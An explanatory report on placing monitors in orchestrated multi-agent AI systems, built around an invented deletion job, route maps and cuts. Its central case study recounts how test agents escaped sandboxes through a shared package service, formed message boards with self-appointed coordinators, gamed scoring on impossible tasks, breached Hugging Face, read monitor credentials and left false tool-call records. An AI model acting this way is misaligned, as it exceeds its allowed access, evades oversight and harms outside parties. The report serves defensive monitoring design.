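# Where to place monitors in an orchestrated AI agent system

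## Orchestrated agent systems and what a monitor can see in them

In an orchestrated agent system, one AI agent (the orchestrator) divides a job into parts, assigns them to other agents (subagents) and assembles what they return. The message that assigns a part is a delegation. Each agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to do something outside its own text, such as run a command, edit a file or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next request, until it judges the work finished. Product pages and papers also use "planner" or "lead" for the orchestrator, and "helper" or "teammate" for a subagent.

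A monitor is a rule, a model or a person that examines what agents do and can raise an alarm or stop them. The operator of an orchestrated agent system can place one at the orchestrator, on the messages between agents, at the tool calls or at the finished work, and what the monitor can see depends on where it is.

### Why people build them, and how many do

How a team of agents is organized can matter as much as the model it uses. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong et al., 2026) tests the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on 23 hard mathematics problems under three arrangements. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a more elaborate organization, which explores alternative lines of attack and has a team check each promising answer, solved 78%. Each problem is worth more than four percentage points, so the exact gaps mean little, but luck is a less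 likely explanation for the rise from 35% to 78%.

Some agent teams have no orchestrator. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), 16 agents worked in parallel on one codebase with nobody actively steering them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classes that project as a parallel swarm and distinguishes swarms from two other forms. In the centralized form, one orchestrator hands out tasks and collects results. In the hierarchical form, subagents can launch their own subagents. Real systems typically mix two or three forms. The hierarchical form matters for monitoring because some of its delegations never pass through the top orchestrator.

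Orchestration is a common product feature by late 2026. In February, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gained a lead agent that delegates to teammates working in parallel, though users had to switch it on (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). According to Zhang, the Chinese lab Moonshot reported up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 model, then 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6.

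Use is more uneven. The most informative figures are for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in June 2026. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported over 5 million weekly users that month, so this is roughly half a million people. Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once, and only 10.7% never ran more than one. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran more than one. Use is also growing quickly among the heaviest users. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, bases that growth rate on OpenAI researchers' agent use, valued at the prices outside developers pay.

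Emberson's figure covers coding agents of every kind. Johnston and colleagues counted parallel threads that a person starts and supervises, which makes the person the orchestrator. They may well have counted a thread that launches its own subagents as a single thread. The true share of orchestrated use could therefore be higher or lower than 10%. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls true multiagent systems "still in their infancy", but it is referring to agents that deal with each other as long-lived peers. Agents that treat other agents as tools, with a defined input and output, already work together efficiently, and that is roughly what an orchestrator does with its subagents. Orchestration is most likely routine inside at least one leading laboratory and a growing minority practice elsewhere.

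### An invented system, and one job in it

To make the quantities concrete, we use one hypothetical system as an example throughout. In it, a company uses one orchestrator and 20 subagents to maintain its software, and the system handles 200 jobs a day.

| | Per day | Per job, on average | Average interval, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegations | 2,000 | 10 | 43 seconds |
| Tool calls | 40,000 | 200 | 2 seconds |
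| Final outputs | 200 | 1 | 7 minutes |

At ten seconds per tool call, one person would need 111 hours to review a single day's calls, which is about 14 people working full eight-hour shifts. People can read the final outputs, or a good part of them, but software has to read most of the tool calls.

Suppose one of the 200 jobs begins with a request to delete the fake customer accounts left over from last month's load test (a simulation of heavy traffic) and repair the clean-up script that should have deleted them. This request is the first record. The user, the orchestrator and whoever keeps the system's logs can read it. Subagents in this system see it only if the orchestrator passes it on. Otherwise, a subagent cannot tell when its assignment differs from what the user wanted.

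Next the orchestrator plans. It may look through the code first, and it writes out a list of parts and its reasoning (the chain of thought, meaning the text a model produces before it acts or answers). The company that runs the model can read the chain of thought, but a customer who rents the model over a network may get only a summary, or nothing. Planning deserves a monitor's attention because mistakes are easy to make at this stage and do more harm later. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of agent systems by whether they arise before, during or after execution, and notes that an error in the plan can spread before any subagent has acted. Missing parts, conflicting dependencies and plans that break a security policy all arise at this early stage. Such failures are also hard to trace to one faulty agent. Suppose the user wrote about accounts from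 the load test, but the orchestrator writes "inactive accounts" in its plan. Even if every subagent does its part correctly, the system will delete the accounts of real customers who have not logged in for a while.

The orchestrator then sends ten delegations for this job. One is to list the inactive accounts, another to delete them and a third to find the fault in the script. The last ones cover a test and a note in the documentation. Each delegation leaves a message that the orchestrator, the receiving subagent and any monitor on the channel between them can read. It may also leave a record of which tools the subagent is allowed to use.

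The subagents act through tool calls. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a call as

$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s')$$

where $d$ is the tool, $u$ the inputs the agent supplies, $s$ the state of the environment before the call, $f$ the feedback the agent gets, and $s'$ the state afterwards. The notation is useful for monitoring because it separates what a log normally holds from what it doesn't. A log can easily hold $d$, $u$ and $f$: the database tool, the command to delete accounts marked inactive, the reply "4,312 rows deleted". The new state $s'$ is the database itself. Whether those 4,312 accounts belonged to real people is a fact about $s$ and $s'$, and a monitor that wants to know it must go and look, preferably before the deletion.

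Who can read the tool calls depends on how the company built the system. The subagent that makes a call and the software that executes it both have access to it, but the orchestrator in the invented system does not see individual tool calls. Many companies confine each agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach. Some send requests through a gateway, a service outside the sandbox that requests must pass through. The gateway can keep its own copy of every request where the agents can't reach it.

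The orchestrator receives only the returned result, usually a summary. About twenty tool calls become "Deleted 4,312 inactive accounts, no errors." Anyone who reads only the returned results depends on the subagent to report its work accurately and completely. The orchestrator may also be missing earlier context. Many agent frameworks keep only the most recent text in the model's context, and Wang and colleagues point out that early but important instructions can be lost this way. The user's original wording may be gone by the time the last subagent reports.

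Finally, the orchestrator decides that the job is done, assembles the pieces and writes the final output, which consists of a proposed change to the script and a message telling the user that the leftover accounts are gone. The decision can be wrong, because agents can stop too early or delegate in circles and never stop. Finished work can also be faulty; a software build, for example, can run to completion and still contain bugs. More people read the final output than any other record of the job, since it goes to the user and perhaps a code reviewer, but it also holds the least detail. It reduces two hundred tool calls to one page, and nothing on that page indicates that the wrong accounts were removed.

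Zhang describes a job of this kind as a graph. Its points are events: orchestrator decisions, launches of subagents, messages, tool calls, returned summaries and the steps that combine them. Its lines show which events depended on which, such as which decision authorized a tool call. Companies that keep a separate log for each agent record the events but not these dependencies. An investigator who finds the deletion in one subagent's log then has to trace it by hand to the delegation, the plan behind that delegation and the request the plan was meant to serve. This is slow with 2,000 delegations a day, and a shared job number on every record would remove most of the work.

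### When a monitor acts, and what it reads

A blocking monitor must approve an action before it happens, while an after-the-fact monitor reads the record afterward. In the example, only a blocking monitor could have saved the accounts; one that read the log an hour later could at best have prompted someone to restore a backup. A company can use both kinds. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a 1,000-agent mathematics run in which Anthropic did so. OpenAI and Anthropic also run after-the-fact monitors over the agents they use internally, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*.

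Blocking slows the job down. If a check takes two seconds and a job makes 200 tool calls one after another, the checks add nearly seven minutes (less when subagents work in parallel). A blocking monitor must also decide based only on what the job has done so far. An after-the-fact monitor can take longer, use a more expensive model and read the whole job at once. Designers of a blocking monitor must also choose what happens when it breaks down. The system can fail closed, refusing actions so that work stops, or fail open, letting actions go ahead unchecked.

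Monitors also differ in what they read. An action monitor reads tool calls, messages and their results, while a reasoning monitor reads the chain of thought. In the example, the orchestrator's reasoning might include "the user wants inactive accounts removed", and a reasoning monitor that also had the request could catch the slip before the orchestrator delegated anything. An action monitor at the database would see an agent with the right permissions run a valid command. But a reasoning monitor can miss an action if the model never writes down the reason for it, whereas a call made through a logged tool still leaves a record that an action monitor can read.

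Three quantities describe how well a monitor works at a given place. Coverage is the share of harmful episodes that leave a visible sign there. Recall is the share of those visible episodes that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The share of harmful episodes a monitor catches is coverage times recall. For example, if 40% of harmful episodes leave a sign in the final output, a monitor there with 90% recall catches 36% of them. A perfect monitor there would catch 40%, and catching more than that would require monitoring somewhere else.

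A monitor's false-alarm rate is of little use without the number of items it checks. In the invented system, a rate of 1% produces about two false alarms a day on final outputs, 20 on delegations and 400 on tool calls. A person or another piece of software has to handle those 400 alarms every day.

### Chokepoint or single point of failure

The orchestrator looks like the natural place for a monitor. It has the user's request and writes the plan, and in a system where only the orchestrator delegates, it issues all 2,000 daily assignments. This makes it a chokepoint for delegations, which means a point through which every action of a given kind must pass, so that one monitor can see all of them. A monitor there reads a twentieth as many items as a monitor on tool calls, and it can see how the parts of a job fit together, which no monitor on a single subagent can.

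The orchestrator is not a chokepoint for tool calls, because the 40,000 calls go directly from the subagents to the tools. Its position makes it attractive to monitor but also dangerous to rely on, because it is a single point of failure, a part whose failure or corruption disables everything that depends on it. Wang and colleagues warn that a compromised agent can lead other agents into unauthorized actions, and a compromised orchestrator could do this to all 20 subagents. The deleted accounts show that this can happen without malice.

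The same mistake can get past a monitor. Suppose the company puts a blocking monitor on tool calls and has it check each call against the subagent's assignment. The assignment says to delete inactive accounts, so the monitor approves a call that deletes them. But the assignment came from the agent that made the mistake. A monitor that compared the call with the user's own words might have caught it.

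Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how well agents' actions are overseen as one of three things the public should be able to track. Whoever places the monitors needs to know how useful the orchestrator's view is, and which monitors would still work when the orchestrator is wrong. That depends first on what the agents can do without going through the orchestrator, which is a chokepoint only if they can't bypass it.

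## Finding every route by which agents act and communicate

The company can find out what its agents can do without the orchestrator by mapping everything they can reach, marking where each proposed monitor would go, and looking for paths that bypass it.

### Drawing the map

The map is a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The points are the agents, the tools, the shared stores (any place where more than one agent can leave data), the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) and the outside services. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first can change something at the second or get information to it. The map must include arrows that no agent has used yet, because it covers what could happen in any job, while Zhang's graph of a job records only what happened in that job.

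Suppose the invented company's 20 subagents work in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and reach the web through a gateway. They also use the customer database, the code repository and a package store. The package store is an internal service that supplies ready-made software components, so the sandboxes don't have to download them from the public internet. When a subagent submits code to the repository, a build server compiles it and runs its tests.

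Architecture diagrams tend to show what each service is for. The package store is for handing out packages, so the diagram shows only an arrow from the store to the subagents. The map should also show whether agents can read from each service, write to it, or make it fetch something. If subagents can write to the store, there is also an arrow from them to the store. If the store downloads missing packages from the internet when a subagent asks for them, there is an arrow from the store to the internet, and the subagent has some control over what travels along it. Some of these routes can be found by reading configuration files, but testing from inside a sandbox reveals more.

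Credentials get their own monitoring points because a credential works for whoever holds it. If someone leaves the database password in a configuration file in the repository, all 20 subagents can reach the database, whatever tools the orchestrator gave them.

### Complete mediation

The standard for a monitor on such a map is complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They added that the system must have a reliable way to identify who is making each request, and that its designers should be wary of relying on earlier approvals, because the requester's permissions may have changed since.

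Suppose that, after the job that deleted 4,312 real accounts, the company puts a blocking monitor on the database tool to compare every deletion with the user's own words. The monitor achieves complete mediation only if every change to the database goes through that tool. A subagent that finds the database password in the repository can connect from its command line instead. If the build server also has access to the database, a subagent's test script can delete accounts when the server runs it. Neither route requires ill intent. A subagent might well try the command line if its database tool is slow or broken, as a human engineer would.

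The two conditions also matter here. If all 20 subagents log in to the database under one shared name, the monitor can't identify which one sent a request, so it can't compare the request with that subagent's assignment. If the monitor grants approval by issuing an access token that lasts all day, a subagent can keep deleting accounts after the user has cancelled the job.

### Cuts

Complete mediation concerns one object at a time. For a whole system the equivalent idea is a cut, which is a set of points that every path from the agents to the outside must pass through. If $G$ is the graph, $A$ the agents, $W$ the outside points that the company cares about and $C$ the points with monitors, then $C$ is a cut when

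$$\text{Reach}(A,\ G \setminus C) \cap W = \varnothing$$

Here $G \setminus C$ is the graph with the monitored points deleted, and Reach is the set of points the agents can still get to by following arrows. The test is whether the agents can still get out. A short program can check this in well under a second for a graph of a few hundred points.

The invented system has three routes to the internet. A subagent can go through the gateway, through the package store, or through the repository and then the build server, which downloads components of its own. Deleting the orchestrator closes none of them, since tool calls don't pass through it.

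| Points with a monitor | Routes to the internet that remain |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Gateway; package store; build server |
| Gateway | Package store; build server |
| Gateway and package store | Build server |
| Gateway, package store and build server | None |

The company needs three monitors, because no two points along these routes would cover them all. By Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, the smallest number of intermediate points needed to cut every path equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate point, which is three here.

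Another option is to change the graph by removing routes, which is how chokepoints usually come about. If the package store and the build server have to make their own downloads through the gateway, every path to the internet includes the gateway, and one monitor there is enough. However, the gateway then becomes a single point of failure for all outside traffic, and a download that a subagent prompted reaches it under the package store's name. Unless the store passes on the subagent's identity and the job number, the monitor can't identify which subagent prompted the request.

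Monitors could also be placed in the software that executes the subagents' tool calls, since every route begins with a call. This placement would cover almost every route, but a single call can start a program that keeps sending requests for hours, and those later requests are not tool calls.

A cut guarantees only that every harmful action aimed at the outside passes some monitor. The monitor might still be unable to read an encrypted request, which limits coverage, or fail to recognize a harmful action that is visible, which limits recall.

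### Messages that never reach the orchestrator

The same map shows which agents can communicate. In the deletion job, one subagent lists the inactive accounts and another deletes them. Officially the list goes back to the orchestrator, which passes it on in the next delegation. But suppose the list is long, and the first subagent saves it in the package store, where the second can pick it up:

subagent 3 → package store → subagent 7

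The orchestrator's record still contains two delegations and two tidy results, but not the list. If the orchestrator notices its mistake and sends subagent 7 a corrected assignment, the subagent may still work from the old file, and a monitor that reads delegations will see only the correct instruction.

A single store that all twenty subagents can write to connects all 190 pairs of them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is to keep the machinery that users share to a minimum, because anything they share may carry information between them. Subagents need to read packages from the package store but have no obvious need to write any, so the company can easily take away their write permission. This removes a route, which is better than monitoring it. Where subagents do need a common workspace, the company can record who wrote what and monitor the writes.

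The map's main weakness is that it shows only the arrows somebody knows about. A flaw in the package store's software might let an agent write where the configuration says it can't. One way to allow for this is to draw two maps, one of the system as the company intends it to work and one that assumes agents fully control every shared service they can reach. On the second map, the package store has arrows to everything its server can connect to. If that includes the internet, the sandboxes' isolation depends on the store having no serious flaw.

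### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

That dependence caused damage in the summer of 2026. OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with tests such as ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, without open access to the internet. To install software, the agents used Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran internally on software from the company JFrog. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the service was there partly to reduce contact with the outside, since agents would otherwise have had to fetch packages from public sites. By design, many of the agents logged in to it with the same credential. The service was therefore both a containment measure and a store that large numbers of supposedly isolated agents could reach, and it was connected to the internet.

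On May 12, during training, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in the package service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26 agents were also using the service to reach the internet. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the training of a new, "highly persistent" research model from June 11. The model trained while both the message board and the improvised internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, but that the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The open route therefore probably gave the model practice at unauthorized communication, in addition to leaking information.

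In early July the agents' traffic overloaded the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7 with tens of thousands of agents. Within two days of the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again and started new boards. The fullest account of the following week is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

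Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. They looked for ways to fool the scoring instead. Some thought Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold useful material. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet, and on July 11 they got into the company's production systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. According to OpenAI, its agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions.

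Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had four chances to see what was going on, and three of them came before the first intrusion at Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What followed | Relative to July 11 |
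|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no action in response; agents went on using the package service this way into July | About 6 weeks before |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic probe for open network connections | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 days before |
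| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after the package service had gone down | Responders found that agents had administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, had a rebuilt copy running on July 6 and resumed cyber tests on July 7 | 6 days before |
| July 19 | The security tool flagged unusual activity in the system that manages identities and permissions | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and on July 20 found evidence linking its agents to the breach at Hugging Face | 8 days after |

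The three automatic alerts came from infrastructure monitors on the network, a service's health, and the identity system. None of those monitors checked the agents' writing. They detected side effects, and people had to work out the cause. People identified it correctly on June 27, so neither coverage nor recall was the problem that day. The failure was the later decision to let the run continue. The agents' assignment may have contributed to that decision, because they had been told to hack something and a port sweep would look like part of the job.

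The June responders' findings also didn't reach the people who needed them. OpenAI says that during the July 5 and 6 repair, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating. They treated the problem as a compromised service. The repair removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the specific requests that agents had abused. This closed some of the routes between agents and from the package service to the internet, but others remained, so both arrows stay on the map. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood even the July breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to illegitimate strategies on hard tasks.

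During the five and a half hours on July 19, agents that were now attacking OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. A route map should therefore include the monitors. If agents can reach a monitor's credentials or logs, the company can't rely on that monitor when it most needs it.

A monitor on the package service itself would quite likely have raised an alarm within days, using only a simple rule that counted what agents were writing there, with no understanding of the content. METR examined the part of the service that held the main board and found about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million were messages and pieces of files. METR's impression from a first inspection was that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use of the service.

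### Coordinators nobody had appointed

OpenAI's tests had no orchestrator. Each agent had its own task and was not supposed to know about the others, but the agents produced something like an orchestrated system on the message board.

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger computing budget. The older agent handed over its notes. The new agent decided in its reasoning to set up a way to delegate rather than do everything itself, and went on to send hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, starting near 20% and falling to about 5% as other coordinators took over parts of the work. The agents that accepted its assignments often divided them further. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that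 originated with this coordinator.

Both figures are rough. The 10% comes from comparing the results of two methods of deciding which messages count as assignments. With a sample of 30, the true share of agents that did work that traced back to the coordinator could plausibly be from 17% to 48%. Even 17% would be a lot of influence for an agent that no person had given any authority.

The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the group useful information. Agents developed rules for shared equipment, such as claiming ownership of an item or calling for a hold or a veto. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Anyone could post under any name, and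 after a case of mistaken identity on July 13, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for this purpose.

Orchestration can arise where no monitor covers it. A monitor on an official orchestrator's delegations would have missed all of these assignments. In the invented system, subagents that share a store could likewise take assignments from each other through it while their official delegations looked normal. The monitor therefore needs to cover every channel that can carry an assignment.

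Stopping the coordinator would not necessarily have stopped the group. The first central agent handed over its work without much disruption, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Activity fell steeply after about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Because so many ordinary agents stopped too, the drop gives little evidence about what removing only the coordinators would have done.

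### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI had monitors that read what agents think and do, but they were not running on these tests. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests because the tests were supposed to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also ran without Codex's reviewer, a second model that checks tool calls needing elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought mainly where staff used models for coding, and much less in research runs like these.

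In its August report, OpenAI estimated what two of these would have done:

- The reasoning monitor, in the version that OpenAI was running by August, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.
- The tool-call reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run on which OpenAI tried it. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

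Both estimates are believable. METR quotes agents that wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and about joining the attack, and a competent monitor would probably have caught at least some of them. But OpenAI expanded and revised its reasoning monitoring after the incident, so its developers already knew the test case well. OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate for either monitor, or how many runs it tried the reviewer on. With tens of thousands of agents assigned to hack, the false-alarm rate would largely determine whether anyone took the alert seriously.

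The hypothetical page would also have come later than the real warnings. The port-sweep alert gave OpenAI 14 days, and the outage alert gave it six. The reasoning monitor would have added an explanation. A message reporting that agents in separate sandboxes were planning together would have been harder to dismiss than a port-sweep alert. This is a good reason to run such a monitor, but a weaker reason to think it would have prevented the breach, because the same organization would still have had to respond differently. OpenAI has since written rules for when such pages must lead to a pause.

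Even a small sample of runs would probably have exposed the board. If a monitor had read a random 1% of runs and recognized any use of the board in them, then with 53 agents posting after the first three hours, it would have had a 41% chance of reading at least one of their runs. With 1,200 agents posting, the chance of missing them all would have been about 6 in a million. These figures assume that the monitor reads each run promptly and overlooks no evidence, which is optimistic for transcripts this long.

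### How far to trust the two accounts

No outside investigator has published a check of the monitor estimates. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but doesn't say that these included the estimates. METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI to examine a narrower set of questions, which excluded how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had responded, the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published. The dates in the table above therefore depend almost entirely on OpenAI's own account, although that account is unflattering to the company.

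The METR investigation has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they wrote. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had some 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. Many transcripts were millions of words long, too much to read by hand, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that it can't rule out deliberate deception. The researchers also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, which the transcripts lacked. The broad outline (who communicated, through what, and roughly how much) is still solid because it comes from the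 stored messages, so Jackson and Ford (2026) go a little far in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* when they find these limits more frightening than the incident itself. The claims about who led whom deserve more caution.

The two accounts also differ on the records. METR and Redwood found false records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

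### Keeping the map up to date

After July 19, OpenAI blocked the package service from the research sandboxes, then removed it from them altogether, and for a time refused all outgoing connections from them. Its new rules prohibit high-risk runs from having "direct or transitive" internet access. "Transitive" is the important word, because the agents had no direct connection before the incident, and OpenAI's controls refused one agent that tried to make one. The path through the package service consisted of two connections, each of which looked reasonable by itself.

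An updated list of routes can still be incomplete. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline environment for training and testing. It also reported that the company's strongest models, when they attacked the environment's boundaries, found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Monitoring all tool use is sensible for a company that can't be sure it has found every route.

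The incident also suggests how to test a map. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and join the board. A test with easy tasks and a one-hour limit will therefore find few hidden routes. The invented company would learn more by giving some subagents jobs they can't do with their tools, letting them run for a day or two in a copy of the system with no real customer data, and recording everything they reach.

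The search for routes would need to be repeated, because new ones appear as the system changes. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks relevant to security. For example, one engineer might let subagents write to the package store to speed up a build, and a month later another might let the store fetch missing packages from the internet. Neither change touches the orchestrator or its monitor, but together they give all 20 subagents a route to the internet that the monitor can't observe.

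## Monitoring the orchestrator

A monitor at the orchestrator can't keep agents inside the system, because no route to the internet runs through the orchestrator. Unlike a monitor at the gateway, though, it can assess a job before any agent starts on it.

### What the monitor reads

The monitor reads the user's request, the orchestrator's plan, each delegation and each returned result, plus the chain of thought if the company has access to it. In the deletion job, where the request said "load test" accounts and the delegation said "inactive" ones, the monitor can find the mistake by comparing only those two messages.

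Claude Code includes a check of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. Starting a subagent is one of the actions it checks. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The check has to happen at the handoff because the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message inside the subagent. Everything the orchestrator asked for would look authorized to a monitor that starts reading there.

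When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the full history of its actions before the orchestrator gets the result, because a subagent with a harmless assignment may have read a web page containing planted instructions and followed them. This review can only attach a warning to the result, whereas the earlier check, made when the orchestrator delegates the task, can refuse the delegation. Anthropic gives the classifier's error rates on tool calls in general but not on delegations, so there is no public figure for how well it works on them.

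### What the monitor can do

Rejecting the plan wastes the least work, since no subagent has started yet. The monitor can also approve the plan but limit the tools each subagent gets. Only one of the ten delegations in the deletion job needs to delete anything from the database. If the monitor removes that ability from the other nine, it only has to read one delegation closely. The monitor can also halt the job, which stops new delegations, but subagents that are already working will continue unless the software that runs them stops them too.

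Rejecting a plan helps only if the next plan does not repeat the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to the failure. The agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 of these runs, usually by retrying or replanning. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

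If a monitor rejects the deletion plan without explaining why, the orchestrator could easily reply with a plan to delete the inactive accounts in smaller batches. The monitor would do better to return the user's original sentence and point out that it doesn't contain the word "inactive".

### A harmful job in harmless parts

The best argument for monitoring the orchestrator is that a job can be harmful even when none of its parts are. Suppose an employee of the invented company writes, "The auditors come on Friday. Make sure they can't see which customers we overcharged in March." A well-trained orchestrator would probably refuse, and the monitor is there in case it doesn't. In this example, the orchestrator goes along with the request, splits the job into four parts, and delegates each to a different subagent.

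| Delegation | Share of ordinary jobs with a part like this | Such jobs per day |
|---|---|---|
| List the March invoices that exceed the price list | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Cut the billing service's log storage from a year to 30 days | 1 in 50 | 4 |
| Remove old working tables from the billing database | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| Replace the oldest backup with a fresh one | 1 in 50 | 4 |

Each delegation is ordinary maintenance, so a monitor that reads only one of them has no good reason to flag it. If the company set the monitor to flag every such task, the monitor would raise about 20 false alarms a day.

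The combination is far rarer. If the four parts occurred independently, all four would appear in the same harmless job once in 100 × 50 × 20 × 50 = 5 million jobs, or once in 68 years at 200 jobs a day. They aren't independent, because clean-up tasks tend to come together. But even if the combination were a thousand times more common, it would cause one false alarm every 25 days. The monitor at the orchestrator also has the employee's sentence about the auditors, which none of the subagents needs for its task.

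Nobody can write a rule for every suspicious combination in advance. The monitor would have to be a model that reads the whole plan and infers what the tasks would achieve together, and developers would have to test it to find its false-alarm rate. It would still miss the pattern if the four tasks arrived as separate jobs, because no single plan would contain it. Only a monitor that reads across jobs could find it.

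Checking the orchestrator's plans and delegations takes much less time than checking every tool call. At two minutes per plan, one person could read all 200 of the day's plans in six hours and 40 minutes, while reading the tool calls would take about 14 people. A two-second check on the plan and on each of ten delegations adds at most 22 seconds to a job, compared with nearly seven minutes for checks on every tool call.

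### How many failures start with the orchestrator

How much this monitor could catch depends on how many failures begin in the plan or the delegations, and the published figures differ widely.

Wang, Wen and colleagues found that errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and that the visible symptom came much later. Of the 95 runs, 13 went wrong when the task was set or handed over and 24 while an agent was deliberating, which together make up 39%. The categories don't separate the orchestrator's decisions from the subagents', so that share is only a rough guide to what a monitor on plans and delegations could see. The clearest cases come from CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a team of specialists for each question. In about a fifth of its 59 failures, the manager gave the team a garbled or substituted task, and the specialists never saw the real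 question.

The same study gives a reason to have someone other than the agents read the record. In 68 of the 95 runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. According to the annotations, an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have addressed 74% of the failures, and a statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, would have addressed 67%. These percentages are informed guesses, because nobody reran the jobs with either control. They also come from an AI annotator, Claude, whose judgments no person systematically checked. In 59% of the runs that allowed a comparison, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of the decisive mistake that human labellers had marked. All the runs were question answering or programming, and nearly all left shared and outside systems untouched.

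Other studies count the orchestrator's failures directly:

- *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) put GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in charge of four systems and attributed most failures to the orchestrator, with a high of 79% in a system that retrieves documents.
- *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for working out which agent caused a failure, attributes 18–29% to orchestrators and planners.

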